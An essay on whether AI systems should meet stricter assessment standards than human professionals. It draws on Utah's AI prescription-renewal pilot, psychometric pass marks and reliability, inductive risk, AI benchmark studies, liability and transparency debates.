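# Should AI systems face stricter assessment standards than human professionals?

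## What assessment standards are, for people and for AI

An assessment standard sets what a person or an AI system must show, and how well, before doing a job. Doctors, lawyers, drivers and pilots qualify through exams and supervised practice, and can later lose their licences. AI systems now do parts of the same work, but developers and regulators assess them mainly through sets of test questions, trials and monitoring. The dispute over whether AI systems should face stricter standards is partly about safety and fairness, and partly about what "stricter" means and how much a test result can show about later work.

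The standards for a doctor and an AI system can be compared directly in Utah, where both have been able to get permission to renew prescriptions since January 2026.

A doctor needs a general licence, which under the Utah Code's *Licensing* provisions requires a medical degree from an accredited school, a pass in the licensing exams and 24 months of residency, the supervised hospital training for new doctors. (Twelve months is enough for a doctor who stays in a Utah residency and agrees to lose the licence if they drop out.) The state may also ask for a record of malpractice claims and call the applicant in to meet the licensing board. None of these requirements is specific to prescription renewals, because the right to renew a prescription comes with the right to practise medicine.

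Doctronic is seeking permission for its AI system to renew prescriptions only. In its proposal, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. A licensed doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. For each request, the system must confirm the drug and dose, ask about side effects and recent illness, and check for allergies and dangerous drug combinations. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, as state officials stressed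 in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

### The layers of assessment

Human licensing combines several kinds of evidence because each kind misses something. An exam can test a wide range of knowledge in a few days, but it cannot show how a doctor behaves at the end of a night shift, as supervised practice can. *About Physician Licensure*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards, describes the usual American sequence: a four-year medical degree, a national exam in several parts, and at least one year of postgraduate training, though some states require two or three. Boards also ask about work history, health, malpractice judgments and criminal convictions.

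Written references play a smaller part. Utah requires something similar from doctors licensed elsewhere who want to start work while their application is pending. A health care facility, or two licensed colleagues at the same site, must confirm that the doctor practises at their invitation and under their supervision. Once licensed, doctors must renew their licence every one or two years, in nearly all states with proof of continuing education, and they face discipline if they fail to meet the standards.

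An AI evaluation is any planned measurement of an AI system, from a question set to a field trial. The cheapest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems. Next is adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, for instance by lying to it. Then there may be a supervised trial, in which the system does real work and a human checks each decision, and finally monitoring, once humans check fewer decisions. Doctronic's system has been through versions of the first three. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that an outside red team found potential vulnerabilities under hostile use, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

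The two sets of layers correspond only partly. The federation's account of licensing includes nothing like red teaming, and discipline has no good counterpart for AI. *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, argues that licensing suits AI well enough as a check on competence, but that discipline works by threatening a person who can respond, and a threat is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system behaves. Utah instead has the power to end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

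### Where a pass mark comes from

An exam is designed to measure some quality, called a construct. For a medical exam, this might be clinical judgment. Nobody can observe clinical judgment directly, so the exam's makers write questions that a doctor with good judgment should tend to get right. Somebody then has to decide how many right answers are enough to pass.

Exam boards often set the pass mark with the Angoff method, named after the American psychometrician William Angoff. The board asks a panel of experienced practitioners to picture a minimally competent candidate, one just good enough to deserve the licence. For each question, each judge on the panel estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 for an easy question on drug doses, 0.6 for a harder one and 0.45 for one on a rare disease. That judge expects the candidate to get 1.95 of the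 three right on average. The board adds up each judge's estimates over the whole exam, then averages the totals to get the pass mark. Many boards run a second round after the judges have discussed their differences and seen how real candidates did.

So the pass mark is a professional opinion expressed as a number. It relies on the judges' long experience with trainees, which makes it hard to apply to AI. Judges have no comparable experience with borderline AI systems, and a system may identify a rare disease correctly but get an easy dose wrong. Utah's agreement instead lists measures to track, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no numerical pass mark for any of them.

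### Reliability, and the candidate just above the line

Reliability is how far repeated measurement of the same person or system gives the same result. Test makers usually express it as a number between 0 and 1. Nobody's score is perfectly repeatable: a candidate sleeps badly, or happens to have revised the right chapter. The standard error of measurement turns reliability into points on the exam's own scale:

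standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Here SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely candidates' scores vary. With an SD of 20 and a reliability of 0.90, which is respectable for a professional exam, the result is 20 × √0.10, or about 6.3 points.

Suppose a candidate scores 203 on an exam with a pass mark of 200. A band of two standard errors either way runs from roughly 190 to 216, and such a band should contain the candidate's true level, meaning their average over endless versions of the exam, about 95% of the time. We can therefore conclude only that the candidate is near the pass mark. Even if their true level is 203, they would fail a new version about one time in three. A candidate with a true level of 197 would pass about one time in three. Given three attempts, and learning nothing in between, that weaker candidate would pass at least once about two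 times in three, which is one reason the limits many state boards place on attempts matter.

An AI model can also answer the same question differently on two runs, though a tester can repeat the question far more often than a human candidate would tolerate. Human reviewers can disagree with each other too. In the Utah trial, when a first doctor withheld approval and asked for more information, a second doctor disagreed in most cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. An agreement rate therefore depends partly on which doctor reviews the case.

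### Validity belongs to the interpretation

A test can be highly reliable, meaning that it gives repeatable results, and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion people draw from a score. Predictive validity is a narrower concept. It is how strongly scores are associated with later performance at work, and it is often reported as a correlation.

Most specialists now avoid calling a test itself "valid". The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in the 1980s that the inference drawn from a score needs support, as does the action taken on it. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* adopt much the same view. Three American associations, of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, have published this guidance jointly since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. One exam may be good evidence that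 a graduate knows pharmacology, weaker evidence that the graduate will prescribe well, and no evidence of honesty. Some theorists object that this definition of validity combines two separate questions, what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified. The objection is reasonable, but licensing requires answers to both.

Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, used the framework from the *Standards* to review medical licensing exams. It has five sources of evidence:

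- content: whether the questions represent the work
- response process: whether candidates and examiners handle the test as intended
- internal structure, which includes reliability
- relations to other variables, such as later performance
- consequences, including the effects of the pass mark and of wrong decisions

Of the 73 papers in the review, only 24 contained any validity evidence, and only four addressed internal structure. The team found correlations with some patient outcomes, but nothing showing that the exams cause better care. Human licensing is older than AI evaluation, but it is not necessarily well proven.

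Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, proposed treating validity as an argument with separate steps, each of which can fail. In a licensing exam, the board scores what the candidate did, uses the score to estimate how they would do on all similar questions, uses that estimate to predict their performance at work, and then decides whether to license them. Separating the steps helps in interpreting Doctronic's 500 consultations. Somebody had to decide when two treatment plans matched, and if they did that well, the result may hold for other urgent-care patients. But it would take separate evidence to extend the result from a patient who wants a sore throat diagnosed to one who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for six years and feels fine.

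The American College of Physicians has most strongly questioned the final step, from good performance to permission to act alone. In a letter about the pilot, it argued that agreement rates between the system and its reviewers do not by themselves establish that the system is safe to use independently. It added that a doctor handling a refill request may notice that a condition is getting worse. One can accept this argument without doubting the agreement figures.

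### Three senses of "stricter"

A higher pass mark means that the candidate must perform better. On the imaginary exam, the board moves the line from 200 to 210.

Requiring stronger evidence means requiring more certainty about the same level of performance. The board keeps the passing score at 200 and doubles the number of questions, which cuts the standard error from 6.3 points to about 4.5. The candidate with a true level of 197 now passes one time in four instead of one in three. For an AI system, the equivalent is a longer trial. If the system makes no serious errors with 250 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 in 80, at the usual 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, that upper limit falls to about 1 in 400.

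Wider coverage means testing more kinds of behaviour, or testing for longer. For example, the board might add an assessment of how candidates talk to frightened patients, or a regulator might keep sampling an AI system's decisions after approving it.

A standard can become stricter in one of these respects and looser in another. Suppose the board raises the pass mark from 200 to 202 and, to save money, halves the length of the exam. The standard error rises to about 8.9 points. A weak candidate with a true level of 190 would then pass about 9% of the time, up from about 6%, because the shorter exam leaves more to luck.

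The Utah pair is mixed in the same way.

| | Doctor | Doctronic's AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | A fixed mark on the licensing exams | Agreement with doctors, with no published figure |
| Evidence | Outside examiners, plus 24 months of supervised practice across many tasks | Every decision checked for 1,250 patients, on one task |
| Coverage | Medicine in general at entry; conduct and continuing education at renewal | Renewals of 191 drugs; monthly checks on a sample of decisions |

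Doctors face a much stricter standard on breadth. The AI system faces a stricter one on continued checking, because no state board reads a monthly sample of a doctor's refills, and Utah even forbids its licensing division to require a cognitive test at a set age unless the test meets ten conditions. The comparison on evidence is harder to call. The system's decisions get closer scrutiny than a resident's refills are likely to, but Fierce Healthcare notes that the early results came from Doctronic's own physicians and that the state was only then starting an independent review. Medical licensing exams, by contrast, are graded independently. Utah has since announced outside evaluators and a new round of clinical pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

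The public debate has the same ambiguity. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, is among the experts who want AI prescribers to meet rigorous standards similar to those for human doctors. This is a demand for equal performance if "standards" refers to the pass mark, but if it refers to coverage, it could mean years of testing on things the system will never do.

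Some hold that AI systems should face a stricter standard than people in at least one of the three senses, because a single flaw can affect every copy of a system and because people understand these systems less well than they understand each other. Others defend a parity standard, under which an AI system is approved once it performs as well as a competent human in the same job. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, for example, would hold the makers of diagnostic devices to the standard of the physician the device replaces. A third group thinks that people and AI systems fail in such different ways that each needs its own tests, and that it makes little sense to ask which standard is stricter until those tests exist.

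## The case for stricter standards for AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, wants evidence that AI systems perform well, both before they start treating patients and while they do so. "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance," it wrote in an October 2026 framework, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025), a BMJ blog post on health chatbots, makes a similar point that doing well in exams is not the same as keeping patients safe.

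Either sentence could describe a newly qualified doctor, who also has to do more than pass exams. A case for holding AI to a stricter standard than the doctor needs a further premise about how the two differ. Supporters offer four: wrongly approving an AI system does more harm, examiners know less about AI systems than about people, AI systems are harder to hold to account, and they are easier to test. These premises support different kinds of strictness, and none by itself requires AI to outperform people.

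### The cost of a wrong approval

No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need to be more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel introduced in the 1960s.

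For a regulator, the hypothesis is that an AI system is good enough for the job. Let p be the chance that it is not, A the harm from approving a bad system, and R the harm from refusing a good one. Approval does less expected harm than refusal when

p × A < (1 − p) × R, which is the same as p < R ÷ (A + R)

If a wrong approval would do nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the regulator needs to be 90% sure that the system is good enough. If it would do 99 times as much, the regulator needs to be 99% sure. The second case requires stronger evidence, but not better performance from the system. In a trial, greater certainty requires more cases. For example, to show with 95% confidence that serious errors happen less than once in 1,000 cases, a trial would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. For 99% confidence, it would need about 4,600.

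Wrongly approving an AI system harms more people than wrongly approving a doctor, because software can reach millions of users "with the push of a button", in the words of a column from Mayo Clinic Platform, while a doctor sees one patient at a time. Under the formula, however, scale alone does not raise the required confidence. If a system serves a thousand times as many patients as a doctor, approving a bad one does a thousand times the harm, and refusing a good one withholds help from a thousand times as many people. A and R grow by the same factor, so the threshold does not change.

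Scale also matters because the cost of a trial does not grow with later use. Spending $5 million to check one doctor would be absurd, but the same trial could be worth the money for a system that will handle millions of prescriptions, even if it only slightly reduced the chance of wrongly approving or refusing it. A wrong refusal is also easier to correct than a wrong approval, because the regulator can approve the system next year but cannot undo a death. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) lists reversibility, the severity and distribution of errors, and the feasible alternatives among the considerations an assessor should use to justify the evidence required.

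Critics of the stakes argument focus on the alternatives to AI. *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* (2026) says that primary care gets 10–15% of diagnoses wrong and that delays in care also cause deaths. It adds that one in seven people in the UK now turn to a chatbot instead of their family doctor, a quarter of them because of waiting times. This is a good objection to anyone who counts only the AI system's errors, but the formula can include the harm from waiting in R. The stakes argument therefore cannot support one fixed standard for all medical AI. Where patients would otherwise see nobody for months, a regulator should accept weaker evidence than where they could see a doctor tomorrow.

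A developer might reply that it only has to publish an error rate and the regulator should weigh the harms. Rudner answered a similar objection, that scientists merely report probabilities, by pointing out that reporting a probability means accepting that the figure is correct, which again requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that researchers take inductive risks much earlier, when they choose a method and classify their data, and that the people who make the final decision never see those choices. In Doctronic's study, a generous rule for matching treatment plans would have raised the agreement rate, and a regulator who saw only the final 99.2% could not correct for it.

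Douglas also shows that a strict statistical test does not always favour caution. In animal research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer, scientists who demand a higher level of statistical significance before attributing tumours to a chemical raise fewer false alarms but miss more real carcinogens. With AI, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. A system will usually pass a small trial if critics must produce statistically significant evidence of harm, but the same trial is inadequate if the developer must show that serious errors are rare.

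*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public first set an acceptable failure rate for each high-risk use of AI, as aviation did with its figure of one in a billion, and that developers then have to show that their systems meet it before release. These rates would supply a pass mark, which the stakes argument alone does not. No major jurisdiction has set them for AI.

### Failing at easy things

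A medical licensing exam covers a small part of what a doctor will encounter, and examiners infer the rest from what they know about people. They assume that a graduate who can adjust insulin for someone with kidney failure can also read a label, because people who have the harder skill nearly always have the easier one. If this assumption fails for AI systems, examiners have to test directly for many skills they take for granted in human candidates.

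Suppose a job involves 200 kinds of case, and an exam covers 40 of them, chosen at random. If a system always fails on four kinds and handles the other 196 perfectly, there is a 41% chance that the exam will include none of the four. Asking twice as many questions about the same 40 kinds would not change that chance, but covering 120 kinds would cut it to about 2%. The argument from unfamiliarity therefore supports testing more kinds of case rather than setting a longer exam of the usual type.

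Researchers call this pattern of strong performance with odd failures jagged competence, and *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of it. The researchers, mostly from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related variants. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with AI-assisted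 progress, formally verified by computer, on the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids.

However, the questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks. The team began with failures that people had shared on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Some of the fall to 85.8% also comes from requiring four correct answers in a row, since anyone who is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will manage that only 89% of the time. The results are better evidence that the best models can still get easy questions wrong than of how often they do in ordinary use.

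*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short riddles and found larger failures in earlier models. In one riddle, a user whose boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore asks whether to walk or sail there. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.3%, while the much older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. All eight models always answered ten of the questions correctly, and none ever answered three others correctly. The study had no formal human baseline. The paper describes ten runs per question, but there were probably only three, because it also gives a total of 300 responses per model and the scores by category fit three runs.

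Good average performance can hide weak spots, even on a simple task. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes neural networks trained on a single prediction task. Their average error was less than one-thirtieth of the researchers' target, but on specially constructed inputs, some of their predicted probabilities were wrong by about 25 percentage points. Benchmark scores are usually averages too, so developers can raise them without fixing the worst failures.

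Models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and may share more of our common sense than the riddles suggest. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), the median person scored 70.1 on a scale of common sense, and the model Mistral-Large scored 81.3. The two figures are not directly comparable, because each person rated only 50 statements and each model rated all of them. Still, the result should make us less confident that models are alien in general. But an examiner can't tell from such a score whether a particular model has four weak spots in 200, because the imaginary system with those weak spots would be right about 98% of the time.

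A better objection is that unfamiliarity is temporary. Examiners learned what to expect of trainees by watching thousands of them, and they could learn about a model the same way. Some of this is already happening, but developers often replace their models, and a new version may have different weaknesses. The setting can change too. Stanford Medicine (2025) gives the example of a sepsis alert, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, which might work perfectly in one hospital and fail in another with different staffing. Wider coverage therefore means testing in more places and repeating the tests after updates. The argument would be much weaker for a model that stayed the same for ten years in one hospital.

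### Who answers for a mistake

Doctors know that if they harm a patient, they may have to explain their decision, defend a lawsuit or give up their licence. Licensing is therefore only part of the public's protection against bad doctors. If nothing similar restrains an AI system, regulators have to check more before they allow its use.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. We usually hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does if they could control it and foresee its behaviour. Matthias argued that with machines that learn from experience, there may be nobody who meets this condition, so it would be unfair to blame anybody. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* considers whether boards could discipline the programmers instead, and finds that this makes less sense the more independently the system operates. It proposes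 licensing the system itself in advance if it gives professional advice without human supervision. Such licensing could require stronger evidence, wider coverage or both, but the responsibility gap gives no reason to raise the pass mark.

One reply is that a company stands behind every commercial AI system and can be sued. A company that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to prevent them, just as a doctor does. In *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Tobey (2018) predicted that as software took over professional work, courts would face growing pressure to hold the people who made it responsible. In a brief on liability summarised by Nonalgorithmic, the AMA similarly assigns responsibility to developers for what they design and build, to health systems for how they use it, and to doctors for the judgments they can meaningfully exercise. A company may be able to pay more than an individual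 doctor, and it can correct a fault in every copy of its software. Utah can also end its agreement with Doctronic, which would be close to striking a doctor off.

It would be a mistake to treat this as a complete answer, because it relies on the law making companies pay.

Tobey found that since 1989 US courts had almost always declined to hold software makers to the professional standards that apply to doctors and lawyers, often because programmers had no uniform training or state licence. New legislation could also limit what patients recover. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model bill under which states would license companies to treat patients through AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, the bill caps some damages for companies in pilot schemes and protects the doctor named as each company's medical director from automatic liability for the AI's outputs. Bettelheim (2026)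 reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that doctors also want protection from liability for AI mistakes.

The accountability argument is therefore stronger in some places than in others. A regulator has much more reason to demand extra evidence in advance where the law caps damages and protects the supervising doctor than where a developer must pay the full cost of the harm its system does. Accountability also involves more than compensation. An injured patient may want to know why the decision went wrong, and it is disputed how well either a doctor or an AI system can explain that.

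### Testing without fatigue

On the imaginary exam with a pass mark of 200, a candidate with a true level of 197 passes about one time in three. Licensing boards accept such errors because they cannot ask a person to sit the exam a hundred times. A model can do so overnight without tiring, and without remembering earlier attempts if the testers keep the runs separate. Averaging its scores over 100 different versions of the exam would cut the standard error from 6.3 points to 0.63, and a model with a true level of 197 would then have about a one in a million chance of passing. According to this argument, the human limits that justify less reliable testing of people do not justify it for AI.

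More testing can also screen out weak candidates without failing more good ones. If the board keeps its single exam and raises the pass mark to 210, the candidate at 197 will almost always fail, but a good candidate with a true level of 205 will fail nearly four times in five, up from about one in five. Douglas notes that changing a test's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and that reducing both takes a more accurate test, such as one with a larger sample. The feasibility of more testing is therefore an argument for requiring stronger evidence, and wider coverage where extra questions are easy to add. It is also an argument against using a higher pass mark as a safety margin, since a regulator who can measure performance accurately has less need of one.

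Regulators and institutions often act without evidence they could obtain. A Mayo Clinic Platform column reports that only 28.2% of the medical devices it discusses had undergone any safety assessment before reaching the market. In law, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) examines the rules, policies and reports of the New York court system and finds repeated calls for error rates and independent tests of AI tools, but this evidence does not exist. Legal institutions rely instead on training requirements, checklists and duties to review the output.

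However, a model can be run thousands of times and still be tested poorly. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that testers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use. A million questions typed by engineers may reveal little about how a system responds to an elderly patient who misspells the name of a drug. Zhao also distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. Questions that resemble normal use may expose fewer unknown faults, but they give better evidence of how the system will perform for its intended users. A regulator with a large testing budget would want to do both kinds of testing.

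Marking the answers can be the most laborious part of a test. Tang used another language model to judge the riddles, after checking how well it agreed with human markers, which is reasonable when each riddle has one clear answer. In Utah, doctors have to read the prescription decisions, and they get tired. Some harms also take time to appear, however many copies of a model the testers run. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) calls for evidence about sustained use before companies offer AI for recurring personal advice or companionship, but acknowledges that such research is costly and may delay useful products. It therefore proposes matching the evidence to the role. A tool for one isolated task needs less evidence than an adviser that someone consults for years, and developers can try out reversible safeguards while better evidence comes in. By that rule, a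 system that only renews prescriptions should face a shorter trial than a chatbot that offers patients lifelong health coaching.

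## The case for one standard for both

Someone who receives ten times the right dose of a blood thinner suffers the same harm whether a doctor or a program chose the dose. Supporters of a parity standard therefore hold that regulators owe patients and clients the same level of safety regardless of who or what provides the service. They can accept a longer trial for an AI adviser that people will consult for years, as long as a human in the same role would face equally demanding checks.

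### What a regulator owes the patient

Suppose doctors make a serious error in 3 of every 10,000 prescription renewals, and an AI system makes one in 2 of every 10,000. The state accepted a risk of 3 in 10,000 when it licensed the doctors, so that people could get their medicine. If it requires software to achieve 1 in 10,000, it will reject the AI system and patients will go back to the doctors. Over a million renewals, the stricter standard would lead to 100 more serious errors than using the system would. The patients who suffer those errors gain nothing from the stricter standard, and anyone who defends it should be able to justify it to them.

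Much depends on which humans the regulator uses for comparison. Imagine that a doctor who only just qualifies for a licence makes 6 serious errors per 10,000 renewals, twice the average. An AI system with the same error rate would match a doctor the board is willing to license, but if it replaced all the doctors, serious errors would double. A board can tolerate a few borderline doctors because most of their colleagues are better. Patients can reasonably demand care at least as safe as they would otherwise get. For most of them, this means the care of a typical doctor, so a widely used system should have to meet a higher pass mark than a single new doctor does.

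A system with a low average error rate can still be unsafe for some patients. It could make 2 errors per 10,000 overall but 20 per 10,000 among the 5% of patients with poor kidney function. If doctors treat those patients as safely as everyone else, the system would expose them to nearly seven times the risk they face with doctors. A regulator that owes safety to each patient cannot accept this just because other patients do better. Defenders of parity should therefore want AI to match doctors in every important group of patients, which requires testing on a wider range of patients and more evidence than a single average does.

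Parity therefore mainly means holding doctors and AI systems to the same pass mark. Regulators should also require the same confidence that each has met it, but they may need different amounts of testing to reach that confidence.

### Whether human decisions are any clearer

The most developed scholarly debate on double standards concerns transparency, meaning how far people can find out the reasons for a decision. In 2018, a House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. In fields such as medicine and law, it wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate.

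Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reply that human decision-makers could not meet this demand either. People can give reasons for their decisions, but they often do not know what actually influenced them. A lender may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds and find respectable reasons afterwards. Judges who have settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent that supports it. Appeal courts also rarely overturn a trial judge's impression of whether a witness was honest.

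We accept such reasons anyway, because they are usually enough for deciding whether an action was justified. Zerilli and colleagues explain this using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing's behaviour by its physics, by its design, and by its beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the last of these the intentional stance. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason is enough, and we don't need a scan of her brain. Zerilli and colleagues argue that AI systems can offer something similar. A car insurer's program could show a customer that they would have qualified for the cheapest tier if they had done no more than 10% of their driving at night. If we accept that kind of explanation from people, we should accept it from machines too, and the transparency we require should depend on the stakes of the decision.

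This argument largely succeeds against the committee. A patient has little reason to choose a system whose workings an engineer can follow over a more accurate doctor whose workings nobody can follow. Zerilli and colleagues do think a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would then be little reason to adopt a system that was no better than people. This exception is hard to reconcile with the duty to the patient. Software that is only as safe as a doctor might still be cheaper or available at midnight, and if software could cut errors to a tenth, patients could ask why doctors should be allowed to keep making errors at the old rate.

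Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, offer two arguments for a double standard. They call one the argument from determination, and illustrate it with the Lion Air crash of October 2018 (which they date to 2017), in which 189 people died. A control system on the Boeing 737 MAX relied heavily on one sensor to measure the aircraft's angle. When that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That explanation doesn't help an engineer who wants to prevent the next crash and needs to know that a single faulty sensor could have this effect.

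We sometimes explain human behaviour by its underlying mechanism too, such as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But we can usually examine and change an algorithm more easily than a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that we are more responsible for what algorithms do, and that we should by default make them more transparent than people.

This argument works, but its conclusion is modest. Both sides accept that decisions should be as transparent as they can be without sacrificing too much else. This single principle requires more transparency from software because software can be made more transparent. It does not justify the committee's willingness to sacrifice accuracy, which could be a very serious loss. The argument is also more relevant to what investigators and regulators need than to what a patient needs to hear.

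Their other argument concerns what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes. They imagine a neural network that recognises dogs from 1,200 pixel values. It combines the values into features such as

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

No human concept corresponds to this feature, so we cannot say that the network "believes" dogs have four legs. Another program might produce a readable approximation, but we could not verify that it matched the network's real grounds. They argue that we therefore cannot explain these systems in terms of beliefs and reasons, and can only ask for explanations of their design.

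This is less convincing. Most people cannot say how they recognise a dog, and a radiologist may struggle to say why a shadow on a scan looks wrong. Dennett's test for the intentional stance is whether it helps us predict behaviour, and we can predict that a good classifier will label a picture of a dog as a dog. The formula also explains little about why the network misjudged a particular photograph. The example gives us good reason to distrust tidy explanations of AI decisions, but it does not show what better kind of explanation we could demand.

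In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) disputes the premise that people and AI systems are equally opaque. Supporters of that premise often cite experiments on "choice blindness". Psychologists asked people which of two faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Peters points to follow-up studies in which participants later chose the face they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the changed attitudes persisted a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

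Peters concludes that giving a reason is partly a commitment. Other people expect us to act on the reasons we give and criticise us when we don't, so we tend to make our later decisions match them. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Many AI explanations don't have this effect because they come from a separate program that has no influence on the system that decides. Suppose such a program reports that a prisoner is likely to reoffend because of their age, when the system actually relies on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a parole officer who cited age would be under some pressure to use age next time.

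That refutes the claim that human decisions are never more transparent, but it doesn't justify a general double standard. Peters largely accepts this, claiming only that people are sometimes more transparent and saying that no known study had compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. Mindshaping also doesn't help the prisoner whose case the officer has already decided on ethnic grounds. The contrast with AI is less clear for a language model that writes out its reasons before it answers, because the words it has written influence the words that follow. Testers can measure whether its reasons in one case predict what it does in the next.

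Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* argues that even if people and AI systems are equally transparent, it does not follow that they should meet the same standard. The hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly uniform and change slowly, and we have long experience of where they lead, whereas those behind AI decisions vary from one system to another and change quickly. Human racism, for example, tends to take predictable forms, while an AI system might discriminate in ways that nobody knows to look for. Hill would apply the same rule to a new kind of human as varied and unpredictable as AI, so the objection is not a prejudice against machines.

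Hill's reply is a version of the argument from unfamiliarity, so it matters for assessment standards as well as transparency. But the reply is brief, and Hill asserts the difference in uniformity without measuring it. A regulator could also address unpredictable behaviour by asking for wider testing instead of greater transparency.

### From explanations to assessments

The principle that standards should follow the stakes applies to assessment as well as transparency. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish between checking a decision-maker's qualifications and checking its performance through independent reviews and regular monitoring. For sensitive work such as medical screening and parole decisions, they want both, whether a person or a machine does the job. Applying this rule consistently could subject doctors to more checks. Utah could treat doctors and the AI system equally by sampling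 doctors' renewals every month, as it requires for the AI system.

But an AI system doesn't deserve as much trust as a doctor just because the two are equally opaque. We let doctors practise without understanding their brains because we have other evidence about them. Where an AI system has no comparable record, a regulator would have to test it more to be equally confident in it. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that the assessment should also cover the system's design where a regulator can easily inspect it for a weakness like the single sensor. None of the arguments about transparency is a reason to require the system to make fewer errors than a doctor.

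### The cost of waiting

More testing takes time, and if a system is already better than the people it would replace, the delay harms people. With a million renewals a month, the doctors in the earlier example make 300 serious errors and the AI system would make 200, so each month of waiting leads to 100 avoidable errors. Patients never learn that they were among the 100, which makes these errors easier for a regulator to overlook than errors by a system it has approved.

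*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, is the best-known attempt to count such victims. It compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios that varied how quickly people would buy the cars, how quickly the cars would improve, and how much people would drive. In the long term, waiting led to a similar or higher number of deaths in every scenario, with more than half a million more deaths in the worst case.

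RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios for the United States:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | By 2035 | From the start |
| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
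| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

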